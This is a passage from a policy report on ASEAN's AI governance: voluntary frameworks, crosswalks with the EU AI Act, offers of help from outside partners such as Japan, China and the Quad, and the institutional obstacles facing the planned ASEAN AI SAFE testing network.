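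As the data protection column shows, binding laws can still apply to AI in countries where AI rules are voluntary. Singapore has no AI law, but its data protection regulator can act if a hospital's chatbot leaks patient records. Data protection law is little help if the chatbot instead recommends the wrong dose, and the patient has to rely on medical or consumer law that wasn't written with chatbots in mind.

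### How a crosswalk works

A crosswalk is a table that matches each requirement in one framework to the nearest requirement in another, so that a company can use the same test evidence for both. IMDA's mapping of AI Verify to the NIST framework is one example.

Under both ASEAN's 2024 guide and the EU's AI Act, a Thai airline whose booking chatbot serves customers in Bangkok and Berlin would be expected to let them know that they are talking to a machine.

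| Part of the requirement | ASEAN guide | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The company that uses the system | The company that provides the system |
| What people learn | That AI is in use, what it is for and how it affects decisions | That they are dealing with an AI system |
| When | Not specified | At the first interaction, at the latest |
| Exceptions | None listed, but the whole guide is voluntary | Mainly cases where it is obvious |
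| If the company doesn't comply | No penalty | Possible fine |

The airline follows the more demanding version of each part. Its chatbot opens with a sentence saying that it is an AI system and links to an explanation of what it does with bookings. A tester then starts 50 conversations in Thai and 50 in German, and checks that the sentence appears before the first answer, in the right language, on both phones and computers. The airline can file the same 100 screenshots under both frameworks. Without the crosswalk, it might put the notice in its terms of service, decide that this satisfied the guide, and then have to redo the work for Germany.

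A regional text can greatly reduce the work of matching national frameworks to one another. If each of ASEAN's eleven members had its own framework and matched it directly to every other, they would need 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 crosswalks. If each matched its framework to the ASEAN guide instead, they would need only 11. This is a good reason to have a common guide even if nobody has to follow it.

Relying on the guide loses detail, though. Suppose one country requires a notice in the local language before the first answer, while another accepts a line in the terms of service. Both rules match the guide's advice to disclose the use of AI, but a company operating in both countries would break the stricter rule if it followed only the laxer one. A vague guide therefore helps a company find the relevant rules, but a lawyer still has to compare them.

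The frameworks also differ in purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Table 1. Comparison of voluntary AI ethics/governance frameworks in Southeast Asia* (2025) describes Singapore's as a ready-to-use tool for organisations and Indonesia's as a set of values and ethical principles for businesses. A company can test itself against a checklist more easily than it can prove that it shares a value. The airline's 100 screenshots still don't show what happens when a customer writes in Khmer.

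### How far has anyone adopted the guide?

The evidence is poor. ASEAN itself followed two of the 2024 guide's recommendations, setting up the working group within about a month and producing the guide on generative AI within a year. At national level, Brunei published a guide with nearly the same title in 2025. Malaysia's guidelines have seven principles, like ASEAN's, but may draw more on other international texts. Six members had a national AI strategy when ERIA counted in 2025, and the number was still six in July 2026. The roadmap notes that most of these strategies date from 2021, before the guide existed.

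Nobody seems to have counted how many companies follow the guide. *From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, a Modern Diplomacy essay by Filipino political science graduate Kyle Dane Ballogan, argues that adoption has been unequal because some members lack money, institutions or skills. That is very likely true, but his evidence is the Oxford Insights readiness index, which can't show whether, for example, a bank in Manila assesses its loan model as the guide advises.

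Researchers could do a rough count by opening the 50 most used bank, shop and government chatbots in each of the eleven countries and noting whether each one discloses that it is AI. At five minutes each, the 550 checks would take about 46 hours. Disclosure is the easiest of the guide's recommendations to follow, so if only a third of the chatbots did it, even fewer would probably follow the harder ones. Repeating the count after a year would show whether disclosure had become more common, though not whether the guide was the reason.

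### Should the region have binding rules?

Ballogan wants a binding regional agreement. He argues that AI-driven disinformation and cyberattacks cross borders, and that ASEAN members with weak institutions need a common safety net because they can't build one alone. He points to the EU's AI Act, whose obligations depend on risk and take effect in phases. He also cites ASEAN's 2002 treaty on smoke haze from forest fires as proof that members will accept binding rules about a shared danger.

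A commercial argument also supports his position. If one company spends $50,000 testing a medical chatbot in Burmese and its competitor spends nothing, a voluntary guide leaves the careful company at a disadvantage. A binding rule would hold both companies to the same requirement.

The haze treaty is a discouraging precedent, however. Indonesia, where most of the fires burn, ratified it only in 2014, and the region had one of its worst haze seasons the following year. A treaty can bind governments for years without changing what happens in practice, especially if the country that matters most hasn't joined. The main AI developers are outside ASEAN, so an AI treaty would apply to them only through each member's domestic law. Laos would also gain little from a duty to inspect high-risk systems if it had no inspectors.

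Supporters of voluntary rules usually cite flexibility first. The Lowy Institute notes that ASEAN's approach lets members with little in common take part and gives the poorer ones time to catch up. Speed is a stronger argument for voluntary rules. The 2024 guide took about a year from the ministers' decision to their endorsement. If the May date holds, DEFA will enter into force about 44 months after negotiations began. If negotiations on a binding AI agreement began in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would take effect around September 2030, and its definitions might by then describe products that are no longer sold.

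Business representatives made a weaker argument in a bulletin from ASEAN (2024). They called for regulation based on principles instead of detailed instructions, and cited the success of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But the GDPR is binding, and regulators can impose very large fines under it. Its record supports flexible wording, but if anything it suggests that companies take such wording seriously when they can be penalized for violating it.

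Voluntary rules also carry a risk that their supporters tend to play down. The Lowy Institute warns that each member may drift towards the EU's, America's or China's model, which could leave the region with several incompatible systems. It proposes a regional review of how consistently members apply the principles. This would be worth doing even if ASEAN never writes a binding rule, because at present a government can endorse a guide in Singapore and do nothing at home without having to explain why.

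A comprehensive ASEAN AI act looks like a mistake for now. Like Singapore's proposal for common rules at the UN, it would run into disagreement over what chatbots may say. Testing methods should also stay voluntary, since they change every year.

Incident reporting is a better candidate for a binding rule. It doesn't affect any member's speech laws, and it won't become obsolete when the next model comes out. The members could negotiate it as one of the first programmes under DEFA, with ASEAN AI SAFE passing on the warnings. Vietnam already has a law to attach it to, and Malaysia is writing one, so the two could agree on a single reporting form before either issues its own.

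## Capacity offered by outside partners

An incident form is of little use to a ministry without staff to read the reports, and several ASEAN members would struggle to pay for even one such employee. Outside governments say they want to help. Japan, Australia, South Korea and India all announced some form of cooperation on AI around the ASEAN summit in Manila in November 2026, and China had opened an AI centre for the region in May. Most of these offers are promises without a published budget, and few concern testing.

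### What partners can give

| Help | Who can give it | What the giver may want | Usual problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Governments, development banks, company foundations | Influence, goodwill, contracts for its own firms | It runs out |
| Training | Safety institutes, universities, companies | Officials who know its methods and its people | Courses often teach people to use AI, not to test it |
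| Access to models | Developers | Customers, early news of faults, lighter rules | The developer can withdraw it |
| Test tools | Safety institutes, testing firms | Wider use of its standards | Somebody local still has to write the questions |
| Computing power | Cloud companies, governments that fund data centres | Long contracts, buyers for its chips | Most tests need little of it |

A foreign government can't promise access to an unreleased model unless the company that made it agrees. It can much more easily help pay for a data centre, which looks impressive but does little for testing. For example, a health ministry testing a chatbot in Lao would run short of doctors' time long before it ran short of computing power.

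Partners want something in return, and Japan has put its aims in writing. On 26 October 2025 it proposed an initiative for "co-creating" AI with ASEAN. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes work on joint AI products, governance, skills and infrastructure. The Japanese version, *日ASEAN・AI共創イニシアティブ* (2025), adds that Japan should create new markets, help its companies expand abroad and draw ASEAN's growth into its own economy. It also mentions making ASEAN countries more autonomous in AI. The English page does not mention the new markets.

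Japan's help can still be useful with a commercial motive, and it may last longer because Japan has a reason to continue after the current ministers leave office. But the motive probably affects which projects get money, since a company can earn more by selling a hospital a chatbot than by testing a chatbot's safety.

### Japan's offer

Japan's most detailed commitments date from January 2026, when its digital minister and ASEAN's met in Hanoi. ASEAN and Japan's *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026) has 16 commitments, six of which begin with the word "cooperate", and gives no sums or deadlines. Three items bear directly on safety capacity:

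- Japan and ASEAN's AI working group will work together on testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods, partly through an ASEAN programme on governance and safety testing.
- They will map ASEAN's guide on generative AI to the code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process, a set of voluntary commitments for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries began under Japan's chairmanship in 2023.
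- They will cooperate on a partnership programme for ASEAN AI SAFE, with a focus on capacity building.

The mapping is the easiest of these to check, because anyone can see whether the table has been published. It would also help developers that already follow the Hiroshima code see what ASEAN's guide adds. The testing work could be far more useful, but one workshop a year would arguably satisfy the wording.

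Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced the Japan–ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership in Manila on 17 November, according to the Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI*. She said Japan and ASEAN would use it to seek solutions to urgent problems, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択* (2026), which drew on a summary from the prime minister's office. 72news.ru's *Япония и страны АСЕАН осудили политику экономического принуждения* (2026), citing Kyodo, described the partnership as an exchange of information and good practice. None of these accounts mentions money, staff or a deadline.

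Japan's safety institute took part in the 2025 multilingual test, which exposed the automated judge's errors in Japanese. A Thai or Lao team planning its first test could save weeks by talking to the people who found those errors. To offer this help, the partnership needs a few named specialists with time to answer questions, which would cost much less than a new programme.

Japan is also helping to build AI. In Hanoi its minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, agreed with his Cambodian counterpart to cooperate on a large language model for Khmer, according to The Nation. Hayashi told reporters that many ASEAN countries wanted to avoid "excessive reliance on foreign systems". A model built with Japan's help would still be partly foreign, but Cambodia would have more influence over it than over ChatGPT. The model will need safety tests in Khmer, ideally run by other outside partners as well as Japan.

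### Who promised money, and who promised work

| Partner | Offer | Announced sum | Announced work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety and Security Partnership | None reported | Exchange information and good practice |
| Australia | Digital cooperation package | None reported | Develop AI safety standards, reduce barriers to digital trade, train workers |
| South Korea | AI Companionship Initiative, still a proposal | None reported | Promote AI cooperation and share its benefits |
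| India | Joint statement on disaster management | None reported | Train disaster officials, choose activities and report on progress |
| China | AI innovation centre in Beijing | None reported | Show products, train officials, company staff and students |
| United States, Japan, Australia and India (the Quad) | Access to "trusted AI infrastructure" | More than US$85 million | Technical and financial help across the Indo-Pacific |

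The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) called Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement of Australia's package "short on detail" about funding and implementation. The package does mention safety standards, and Australia's planned AI law would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models. If parliament passes it, ASEAN members could ask to see the results or to have their own people work alongside the evaluators. This could be more useful than a grant because it would give small countries access to models that they couldn't get alone. After the Medicare break-in, Australian officials can also explain what they wish a company had told them, and when.

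President Lee Jae Myung's AI Companionship Initiative is the vaguest of the offers. According to HeadTopics' *South Korea President Lee Jae Myung Proposes AI and Creative Industries Initiatives* (2026), he said that South Korea would lead in letting everyone share AI's benefits. The proposal may become more specific, since ASEAN and South Korea already have a plan of action for 2026–2030 that includes AI. South Korea's safety institute has built agent tests with Singapore, so the obvious next step would be to repeat one of them with another ASEAN member.

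India's statement is narrower, covering the use of AI to assess disaster risks, give early warnings and coordinate the response. But it names the disaster agencies on both sides that have to identify concrete activities and report on progress, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management*. Typhoons and floods are common in the region, and people could die if a flood warning model misses even one valley, so the planned training would be a good place to teach officials how to test such a model.

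The only large sum comes from the Quad, whose foreign ministers announced it earlier in November, according to The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains*. It is for infrastructure, and ASEAN would share it with the rest of the Indo-Pacific. Even a small part could pay for a good deal of safety work. If a small regional secretariat cost $1.25 million a year, 2% of the money would fund it for about 16 months.

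### China's centre

The China–ASEAN AI Industry Innovation Center opened in Beijing on 24 May 2026 under China's industry ministry and a telecommunications research academy. It will show products for farming, healthcare and transport, and bring Chinese and ASEAN companies together. In his *Opening Remarks* (2026), ASEAN Secretary-General Kao said it would also train ASEAN officials, company employees and international students. He did not give the number of places or outline the courses.

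What the training covers matters more than how much of it is offered. A Lao health official could spend two weeks in Beijing learning how a Chinese diagnostic system works, which might make her more likely to buy it. She could also learn how to design a test, find the system's faults and write them up, though the company selling the system may be less keen on that. ASEAN could ask for this second kind of course, in which trainees write their own test questions and produce a report they are free to publish.

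The best argument for Kao's other suggestion, that ASEAN AI SAFE work with China on regulatory sandboxes, is that it could give the region access to Chinese developers. Many people in the region use Chinese models, and Australia or Japan can't tell them much about what a Chinese developer plans to release. A joint trial could let Lao or Indonesian testers work directly with the engineers who can fix the problems they find.

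Kao wanted the cooperation to support a governance framework based on "shared consensus between ASEAN and China", which goes further than a joint trial. If both sides have to agree on what counts as a fault, China could keep a test from covering faults it would rather not discuss. China's rules for generative AI ban content that harms national unity, and the Philippines has a maritime dispute with China, so the two governments would presumably grade a chatbot's answer about the South China Sea very differently. The safest plan is to begin with subjects such as medicine doses, where a Filipino and a Chinese doctor would mostly agree.

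China has also proposed making 2027 a year of ASEAN–China AI cooperation. A themed year brings meetings and exhibitions but does not by itself commit anyone to provide funding. ASEAN could use it to obtain something specific, such as a contact address at each large Chinese developer where ministries can report dangerous faults and expect an answer within a week.

### The San Francisco Declaration

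On 15 November 2026, the United States and partners including Japan, Australia, India and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. It is part of Pax Silica, an American programme that began in December 2025 and covers chips, minerals, energy and manufacturing. Singapore joined Pax Silica at its launch and the Philippines joined later, but The Tribune does not name either as a signatory of the San Francisco Declaration, so it is unclear whether either has signed. The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* described Pax Silica's founding declaration as non-binding.

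The Tribune, citing the Financial Times, reports that the signatories want a joint list of the technologies and supply chains behind AI that need more protection. They worry that a rival could cut off the supply of a mineral, steal a chip design or gain control of a port. The reported terms address security, but include nothing that would help with AI safety testing, such as checking whether a chatbot gives Khmer speakers the wrong dose of a medicine.

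The declaration could still affect safety work indirectly. Singapore's 2025 commitments under Pax Silica cover frontier models, data centres and software as well as chips. If the partners' list leads to rules about whose equipment may go into a data centre, those rules will partly determine which models a ministry can run there. Pax Silica may also lead officials in Singapore and Manila to spend time on supply chains that they might otherwise have spent on evaluation.

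### What the UN offers

Timor-Leste and Laos belong to the UN but not to the network of safety institutes or to Pax Silica. As UN members, both had a right to attend the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue lets countries compare policies, but it doesn't provide funding or train evaluators.

In 2024 an expert group advising the UN Secretary-General proposed a global fund for AI and a network of centres for building AI capacity. It is unclear whether either was operating by the end of 2026. The best-documented UN help for a country like Laos is UNESCO's readiness assessment, which identifies gaps in a government's capacity but does not fill them.

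The clear advantage of a UN fund is that it could pay a Lao evaluator's salary regardless of whether the health ministry bought an American, Chinese or Japanese chatbot. But its money would come largely from the same governments that already make their own offers, and they might earmark their contributions for projects they like. A ministry that needs a tester in 2027 shouldn't wait for the fund.

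### Do many partners leave the region free to choose?

Supporters of this view think that a country with several potential partners can turn down bad terms. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development* reported that an article from Fulcrum, a Singapore-based commentary site, described ASEAN's cooperation with Japan as a "strategic buffer" against US-China rivalry. The Fulcrum article also called such arrangements "suboptimal" and possibly temporary. Takaichi made a similar case for Japan in Manila, telling the leaders of five mainland Southeast Asian states that Japan would help them enhance "their freedom to decide for themselves", according to Anews.

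There is some evidence that Southeast Asian countries can work with rival outside partners. Singapore belongs to an American supply-chain group and has brought American and Chinese researchers together to write a list of safety priorities. Malaysia called for closer work with China on AI governance in the same week that it and the other ASEAN members welcomed Japan's partnership. Neither country seems to have been harmed by this so far.

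But the offers aren't interchangeable. A country that wants to examine an unreleased American model has to deal with the American company that made it, and Japanese training can't replace that access. Having five partners helps most with things that all five can supply, such as courses and software.

Moving from one partner to another can also be expensive. Suppose Cambodia's health ministry builds its tests on free software from partner A. After two years, it has 2,000 questions in A's format and staff who know no other tool, and moving to partner B would cost $60,000 (an invented figure). Partner A can now ask for early access to the ministry's results or preferential treatment for A's companies. The ministry is better off agreeing if the request is less of a burden than spending $60,000 to switch, even if many other partners are available.

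| Term in the first agreement | Cost of leaving after two years | What partner A can demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | Favours worth up to $60,000 |
| Questions and scores stay in a common format | $20,000 | Favours worth up to $20,000 |
| Common format, and two staff also learn a second tool | $5,000 | Favours worth up to $5,000 |

These terms are easiest to get before the ministry signs, when partner A still wants the project. Singapore has lawyers who would think of them. In Vientiane, the official who handles AI may have several offers, most of them in English and none with a price, and she might reasonably sign the first one that covers travel. The claim that having many partners gives a country freedom therefore seems true for Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam, but doubtful for the members that need the most help.

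A country with several partners can benefit from having them check each other's work. If Japan helps build the Khmer model, South Korea's institute could help Cambodia test it. This would work even if neither country were especially generous or neutral, because the testers would gain little by hiding faults in another country's work.

### Do rival offers split the region's standards?

Partners want to shape standards. Before the Manila summit, HeadTopics' *高市長官、ASEANでAI量子技術の共通市場提唱* reported that Japan planned to subsidise joint projects in AI and other technologies over several years, then help turn the results into international standards and national rules. The report presented the plan as a counter to China's digital projects in the region. At the summit, Takaichi said Japan would launch an initiative for a common Asian market in advanced technology, according to ABC Color's *Japón y la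 ASEAN expresan su preocupación por la "coerción económica"* (2026). China could build on Kao's suggestion of a shared framework.

There appears to be no documented case of one partner requiring an ASEAN member to adopt an AI test or security rule that another partner rejected.

Outside partners have disagreed about AI security, though not over ASEAN. On 9 November 2026, Japanese Prime Minister Takaichi warned about the loss of control over frontier systems at an online AI security meeting that France hosted. Japan then declined to join the document that came out of the meeting. Its chief cabinet secretary said the government was still considering its response and shouldn't prejudge any particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Australia, meanwhile, wants a law that requires companies to accept independent evaluation.

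If Thailand borrowed from both countries, it could end up with a voluntary code from one and a legal duty from the other. That would be untidy but workable, because a company that passes the compulsory evaluation hasn't broken the voluntary code. Different rules rarely split a market unless obeying one means breaking another, because a company can otherwise follow the stricter one.

This is most likely to happen with infrastructure. Suppose a partner pays for a Manila hospital's servers on condition that the hospital runs no Chinese models on them. In the hospital's tests in Filipino, a chatbot based on a Chinese open-weight model gives dangerous answers 1% of the time, and the approved alternative does so 3% of the time. Over 100,000 conversations, the security condition would lead to 2,000 more dangerous answers.

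The partner might have a good reason for the rule, such as a fear of hidden instructions in the model's code or training. But an open-weight model on the hospital's own servers doesn't have to send patient data to anyone, so spying is less of a concern than with an online service. The hospital could at least ask the partner what specific risk it has in mind and then test for it.

ASEAN can lower the risk of a split without choosing between its partners. The mapping exercise with Japan is a good model because it treats ASEAN's own guide as the standard that other frameworks have to match. The working group could offer China, Australia and South Korea the same exercise. It could also ask every partner to agree that a member may share the results of any test with the other ten, and consider any refusal when judging that partner's offer.

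## Institutional obstacles to regional cooperation

ASEAN AI SAFE has missed its opening dates, but ASEAN is usually slow to set up new institutions. Three earlier efforts are useful comparisons because they also deal with dangers that cross borders. The AHA Centre in Jakarta coordinates disaster relief. The ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) in Singapore helps national cybersecurity teams warn one another. The 2002 haze agreement commits members to preventing forest-fire smoke from drifting over their neighbours.

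| | AHA Centre | Regional CERT | Haze agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Disaster treaty signed in July 2005 | Ministers welcomed the proposal in 2021 | Signed in June 2002 |
| Operation | Centre launched in November 2011 | Facility opened in October 2024 | In force from November 2003, with Indonesia from 2014 |
| Time between them | 6 years and 4 months | 3 to 4 years | 17 months, or about 12 years with Indonesia |
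| Who pays | Members in equal shares, Indonesia for the premises, foreign donors | Singapore, US$10.1 million over ten years | Voluntary contributions and national budgets |
| Record | Relief in dozens of disasters, 422 trained responders | A task force and a place to train | Satellite monitoring and alerts, but severe haze again in 2015 |

Sources differ on when work towards the regional CERT began. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity* (2024) traces the idea to a technology masterplan that ASEAN adopted in 2015, which would mean the CERT took about nine years to open. The Star's *Asean emergency response team aims to counter regional threats* (2024) dates the talks from 2020. Either way, the haze agreement took effect much faster than the other two bodies opened, yet it has done worst at its main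 job, so speed alone is a poor sign of success.

### Consensus

Suppose each of the eleven governments has a 90% chance of accepting a draft as it stands. If they decided independently, all eleven would accept it only 31% of the time, while at least eight would accept it 98% of the time. The real odds are better because officials consult one another beforehand. But they often reach consensus by removing whatever the most reluctant government dislikes, which can weaken the text even when there is no delay.

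Members also have to reach consensus more than once. *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the SICW AMCC* notes that the digital ministers welcomed the regional CERT in 2021, endorsed its operating framework in February 2023, and endorsed its financial model in February 2024. The ministers usually meet once a year, so a proposal that isn't ready for one meeting can wait twelve months for the next. If the January 2027 meeting in Brunei doesn't settle how to fund ASEAN AI SAFE, the next regular chance is probably in early 2028.

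Abolishing ASEAN's consensus rule is close to impossible, because amending the Charter requires consensus and then ratification by every member (Article 48). Article 20, however, allows a separate ASEAN agreement to set its own decision-making rules. Members could write majority voting into an AI agreement, though all of them would have to accept that agreement first.

When members disagree, the usual workaround is "ASEAN Minus X", which lets willing members go first. Article 21 of the ASEAN Charter allows this only for carrying out economic commitments. A duty to report AI incidents would arguably count as economic if members negotiated it under DEFA, their digital trade pact, but a rule on how police use facial recognition would not. Using the formula also requires consensus, so a government that opposes a proposal can stop the others from going ahead.

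When some ASEAN members go ahead with a treaty before the rest, they can leave out the country most responsible for the problem. The haze treaty needed only six ratifications, so it took effect without Indonesia, where most of the smoke started. Indonesia stayed outside the treaty for more than a decade, while the neighbours who breathed the smoke were bound by it. The disaster treaty (AADMER) needed ratification by all ten members at the time. It took three years longer than the haze treaty to enter into force, according to the dates in ASEAN's *20 Years of AADMER* (2025), but it covered all of them.

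Some AI projects can leave members out more easily than others. Thailand and Singapore can build a good Thai test set by themselves, but a warning system for scams would lose much of its value without Cambodia and Myanmar, where many of the scam compounds are.

Willing governments can also act outside ASEAN. Three of them could quickly sign an agreement on testing without the other members' approval. They would lose the Secretariat's help, and the members they left out would have less reason to adopt the results.

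### Non-interference

The non-interference rule in Article 2 of the ASEAN Charter makes some AI incidents awkward to report. If a Thai bank traces a wave of cloned-voice calls to a compound in a neighbouring country, a report that names the place may embarrass the government there, especially if local officials have protected the compound. Neighbours will probably treat a government's own use of AI to identify protesters as an internal matter, however badly the system works.

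The same article also bars members from taking part in any activity, including the use of their territory, that threatens another member's sovereignty or its political or economic stability. This covers activities by private groups as well as states. A government that knowingly shelters a large fraud industry arguably breaks this commitment, and a neighbour could cite it in a complaint. But the neighbour would have to complain publicly or at a summit, where the accused government could block any decision.

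The AHA Centre avoids the problem by waiting for an invitation. Under its founding agreement (ASEAN, 2011), the affected country acts first and may then ask the centre for help. An event counts as a "disaster emergency" only if that country declares that it can't cope. This works fairly well for typhoons, which are visible on satellite images. But a ministry can keep quiet about a chatbot that has given hundreds of wrong drug doses, so an AI network that waited for requests might hear mainly from its most confident members.

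One way around this obstacle is to report the tool instead of the country. A form could record the model, language, method and number of victims, but not where the attack came from. A developer could use this to fix a safeguard, but the police would still need a separate, more sensitive channel to find the compound.

Peer review is another option. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which serves ASEAN, China, Japan and South Korea, already sends economists to examine its members' economies and publishes many of their findings. In cybersecurity, ASEAN has a checklist of practical steps for following the UN's 11 norms of responsible state behaviour. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and the UN began the checklist in 2020, and ASEAN completed it in 2024. It covers policy, operations, technology, law and diplomacy. Reviewers could use an AI version to check whether a government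 has an incident contact, whether that contact responds, and whether the government tests the chatbots it buys.

Peer review between governments encourages reviewers to be polite. A Malaysian reviewer who knows that Vietnamese officials will examine her ministry next year, for example, has a reason to go easy on theirs. Choosing reviewers at random and publishing the answers to factual questions would help, but governments would still decide which systems to show reviewers.

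Singapore tried a blunter method in 2014 with a law that lets it penalise companies whose fires abroad cause haze in Singapore. The law formally targets companies rather than their governments, but Indonesian officials still objected when Singapore tried to use it. Evidence from another country's forests is also hard to get. A similar law on AI fraud would face the same difficulties, though it might work better against a software company that has assets or customers in Singapore.

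### Equal contributions

Under Article 30 of the ASEAN Charter, the eleven members pay equal annual shares of the Secretariat's operating budget. Unless they agree to pay different amounts, the total is eleven times what the poorest or least interested government will accept. For example, if each paid $50,000, the pool would be $550,000, even if Singapore were willing to give $2 million.

The Charter doesn't require members to fund new bodies in equal shares, but they might do so out of habit. The AHA Centre's agreement also calls for equal contributions, and members must agree on each year's amount by consensus. Its founders added a voluntary relief fund and allowed the centre to raise money from donors, presumably because equal contributions would not be enough.

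Some Southeast Asian governments have accepted other formulas elsewhere. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Timor-Leste belong to the six-state Coral Triangle Initiative, which protects marine life. Its members split 60% of their contributions equally and 40% in proportion to GDP. For 2026 this reduces Timor-Leste's bill from about $176,000 to $106,000. (The budget table appears to have swapped the GDP of the Philippines with that of Papua New Guinea, which is therefore down to pay $190,000 while the Philippines pays $112,000. A formula still needs somebody to check the inputs.)

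If ASEAN AI SAFE cost $1.25 million a year and regional output were about $4 trillion, the Coral Triangle formula would cut Timor-Leste's share from about $114,000 to roughly $68,000 and raise Indonesia's to $243,000. Timor-Leste's share would still be large for a country of its size, so it would make more sense to split a smaller portion of the budget equally, such as 20%.

Governments that pay more usually ask for more control. AMRO's *Members and Voting Power* (2026) describes a $240 billion emergency currency arrangement in which votes depend mostly on contributions. China, Japan and South Korea supply 80% of the money and hold about 72% of the votes, while Indonesia holds 4.4% of the votes. ASEAN members accepted these voting rules for a fund that could rescue their currencies, but they would be unwise to accept them for AI testing if that let the home governments of large developers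 decide which models to test.

Host-state funding is simpler. Singapore agreed to fund and house the regional CERT for up to ten years, at about US$1 million a year, and the facility opened eight months later. Singapore reduced its influence by having the role of overall coordinator rotate every two years, beginning with Malaysia. Still, the team depends on one government's budget, and the other members will need a new arrangement if Singapore does not continue its support after 2034.

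Dialogue Partner money can get a body started before its members finish negotiating. The Japan-ASEAN Integration Fund lists an August 2009 date for a project to set up the AHA Centre (JAIF, 2023). That was four months before the disaster treaty entered into force and more than two years before the centre's formal launch. Indonesia had premises ready in January 2011, and Australia, New Zealand, the United States and the EU also helped (ASEAN, 2011).

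Donors tend to fund temporary projects. A Japanese project to train responders had $1.5 million for 2020 to 2022, according to JAIF's *The AHA Centre Annual Report 2020* (2021), and a four-year project with the EU finished in February 2024. That year, a study for the AHA Centre on sending help outside the region still recommended a robust funding mechanism. For an AI network, a donor could sensibly pay for a first fraud test or a training course, while member governments should pay for the few staff needed every year.

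### Divided responsibility

ASEAN's digital ministers are formally responsible for AI, but many of its harms fall under other bodies. In ASEAN's current list of ministerial bodies, science and central banking have their own meetings within the economic community. Defence and transnational crime come under the political-security community, as does a meeting of prosecutors that joined the list in December 2025. Education, information and health come under the socio-cultural community.

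Suppose a clerk in Manila transfers $400,000 after a video call with a deepfake of her boss. The gang needs only a few minutes to move the money. Officials under the digital ministers know about the tool, those under the crime ministers know about the gang, central banks know how to stop the payment, and prosecutors know about the evidence. If each group first discusses the case at its own yearly meeting, a common response could take more than a year.

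The ASEAN Charter allows the Summit to order joint meetings of ministers from different communities. Disaster officials have gone further by creating a standing platform and working groups that, according to Kao, link 13 ASEAN bodies across all three communities. An AI platform of the same size would need 143 representatives if each body sent one official from every member state. Laos would have to fill 13 of those seats, probably by assigning some overworked officials to more than one.

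A shared incident record would be cheaper. The regional CERT could keep it, because its remit already covers online scams as well as attacks, and it is supposed to maintain a network of contacts in every member state. Its eight functions include exercises, training and industry partnerships, but not taking reports directly from foreign AI developers. The digital ministers could add that function without creating a new body. The CERT could then pass reports of wrong medical doses to health officials and reports of cloned voices to the police.

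### Unequal capacity

Laos may need three years to comply with a rule that Singapore can follow immediately. Members then delay the rule or weaken it, unless they give poorer members more time or send people to help them. In disaster relief, ASEAN has combined a few specialists with many people who use the same method. According to the 2024 study, the region had only three search-and-rescue teams with the international classification for work abroad, but ASEAN's own response and assessment team had 422 members. The AHA Centre has held some of the training in Cambodia, Laos, Vietnam and Malaysia.

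A regional network for testing AI could consist of one or two laboratories and a few hundred nurses, bank staff and officials who can write test questions and mark answers in the same way. The drawback is that the network would depend on the laboratories, which would tend to choose the methods and notice problems in their own countries first.

### Myanmar

Myanmar's crisis affects even technical work. Two months after the February 2021 coup, ASEAN's leaders agreed on a five-point plan to end the violence, but the plan has largely failed. Later that year they stopped inviting the army chief to their summits. Officials working on any project that includes all eleven members have to decide who should represent Myanmar, and Western donors may refuse to fund work that could help the army. The government in Naypyidaw also couldn't close scam compounds in areas it doesn't control, even if it were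 willing to cooperate.

Lower-level cooperation has continued anyway. In September 2021, ASEAN provided the Myanmar Red Cross with medical supplies worth $1.1 million. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CERTs from ASEAN Member States Gather in Singapore for the First Time* (2025), 36 responders took part in ASEAN's annual cyber drill in 2025. They came from all ten members at the time, including Myanmar, as well as Timor-Leste and five Dialogue Partners.

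This approach risks helping institutions that serve the army. The danger is greater with some AI work than with tents and medicine, because a tool for finding fake accounts can also help find dissidents. It would be reasonable for ASEAN to share fraud warnings and medical test questions with Myanmar, but withhold software for monitoring networks or identifying people.

### Access to models

No ASEAN government can force a foreign developer to let it test an unreleased model, and developers can easily ignore separate requests from the eleven members. Article 41 of the ASEAN Charter calls for members to coordinate their external relations and "endeavour to develop common positions", which leaves them free to make their own deals.

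Suppose all eleven Southeast Asian countries ask a developer for two weeks of access before each major release. The developer could offer this to Singapore alone, perhaps with a promise of investment. Singapore would get most of what it wanted, and the other ten would lose the only member of the group with much experience of pre-release testing. This would not require bad faith from anyone, since the developer might simply prefer to deal with one competent team.

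The members could accept this preference and use it. ASEAN already gives each Dialogue Partner a country coordinator, a member state that temporarily manages the relationship on behalf of the others. It could do the same for the largest AI developers. For example, Singapore might deal with Anthropic and Vietnam with a Chinese company, as long as each agreement let testers from other member states take part and see the results for their own languages.

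This would work only if the developer gained something too. Well-made sets of test questions in ten languages would be worth more to it than a joint letter, because it probably can't write them itself. The coordinator would still see more than the others, and the developer could still end the arrangement. For many local harms, though, the region could settle for less, such as a fixed version of a public model and two weeks' notice of updates.

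### What ASEAN AI SAFE most resembles

The network most closely resembles the regional CERT. The digital ministers oversee both, each is based in a state that promoted it, and both are for sharing knowledge among national authorities that keep all the power. The network's planned council of senior officials looks more like the AHA Centre's board, but the AHA Centre is backed by a treaty and can legally sign contracts and own property, while the network so far has only a declaration.

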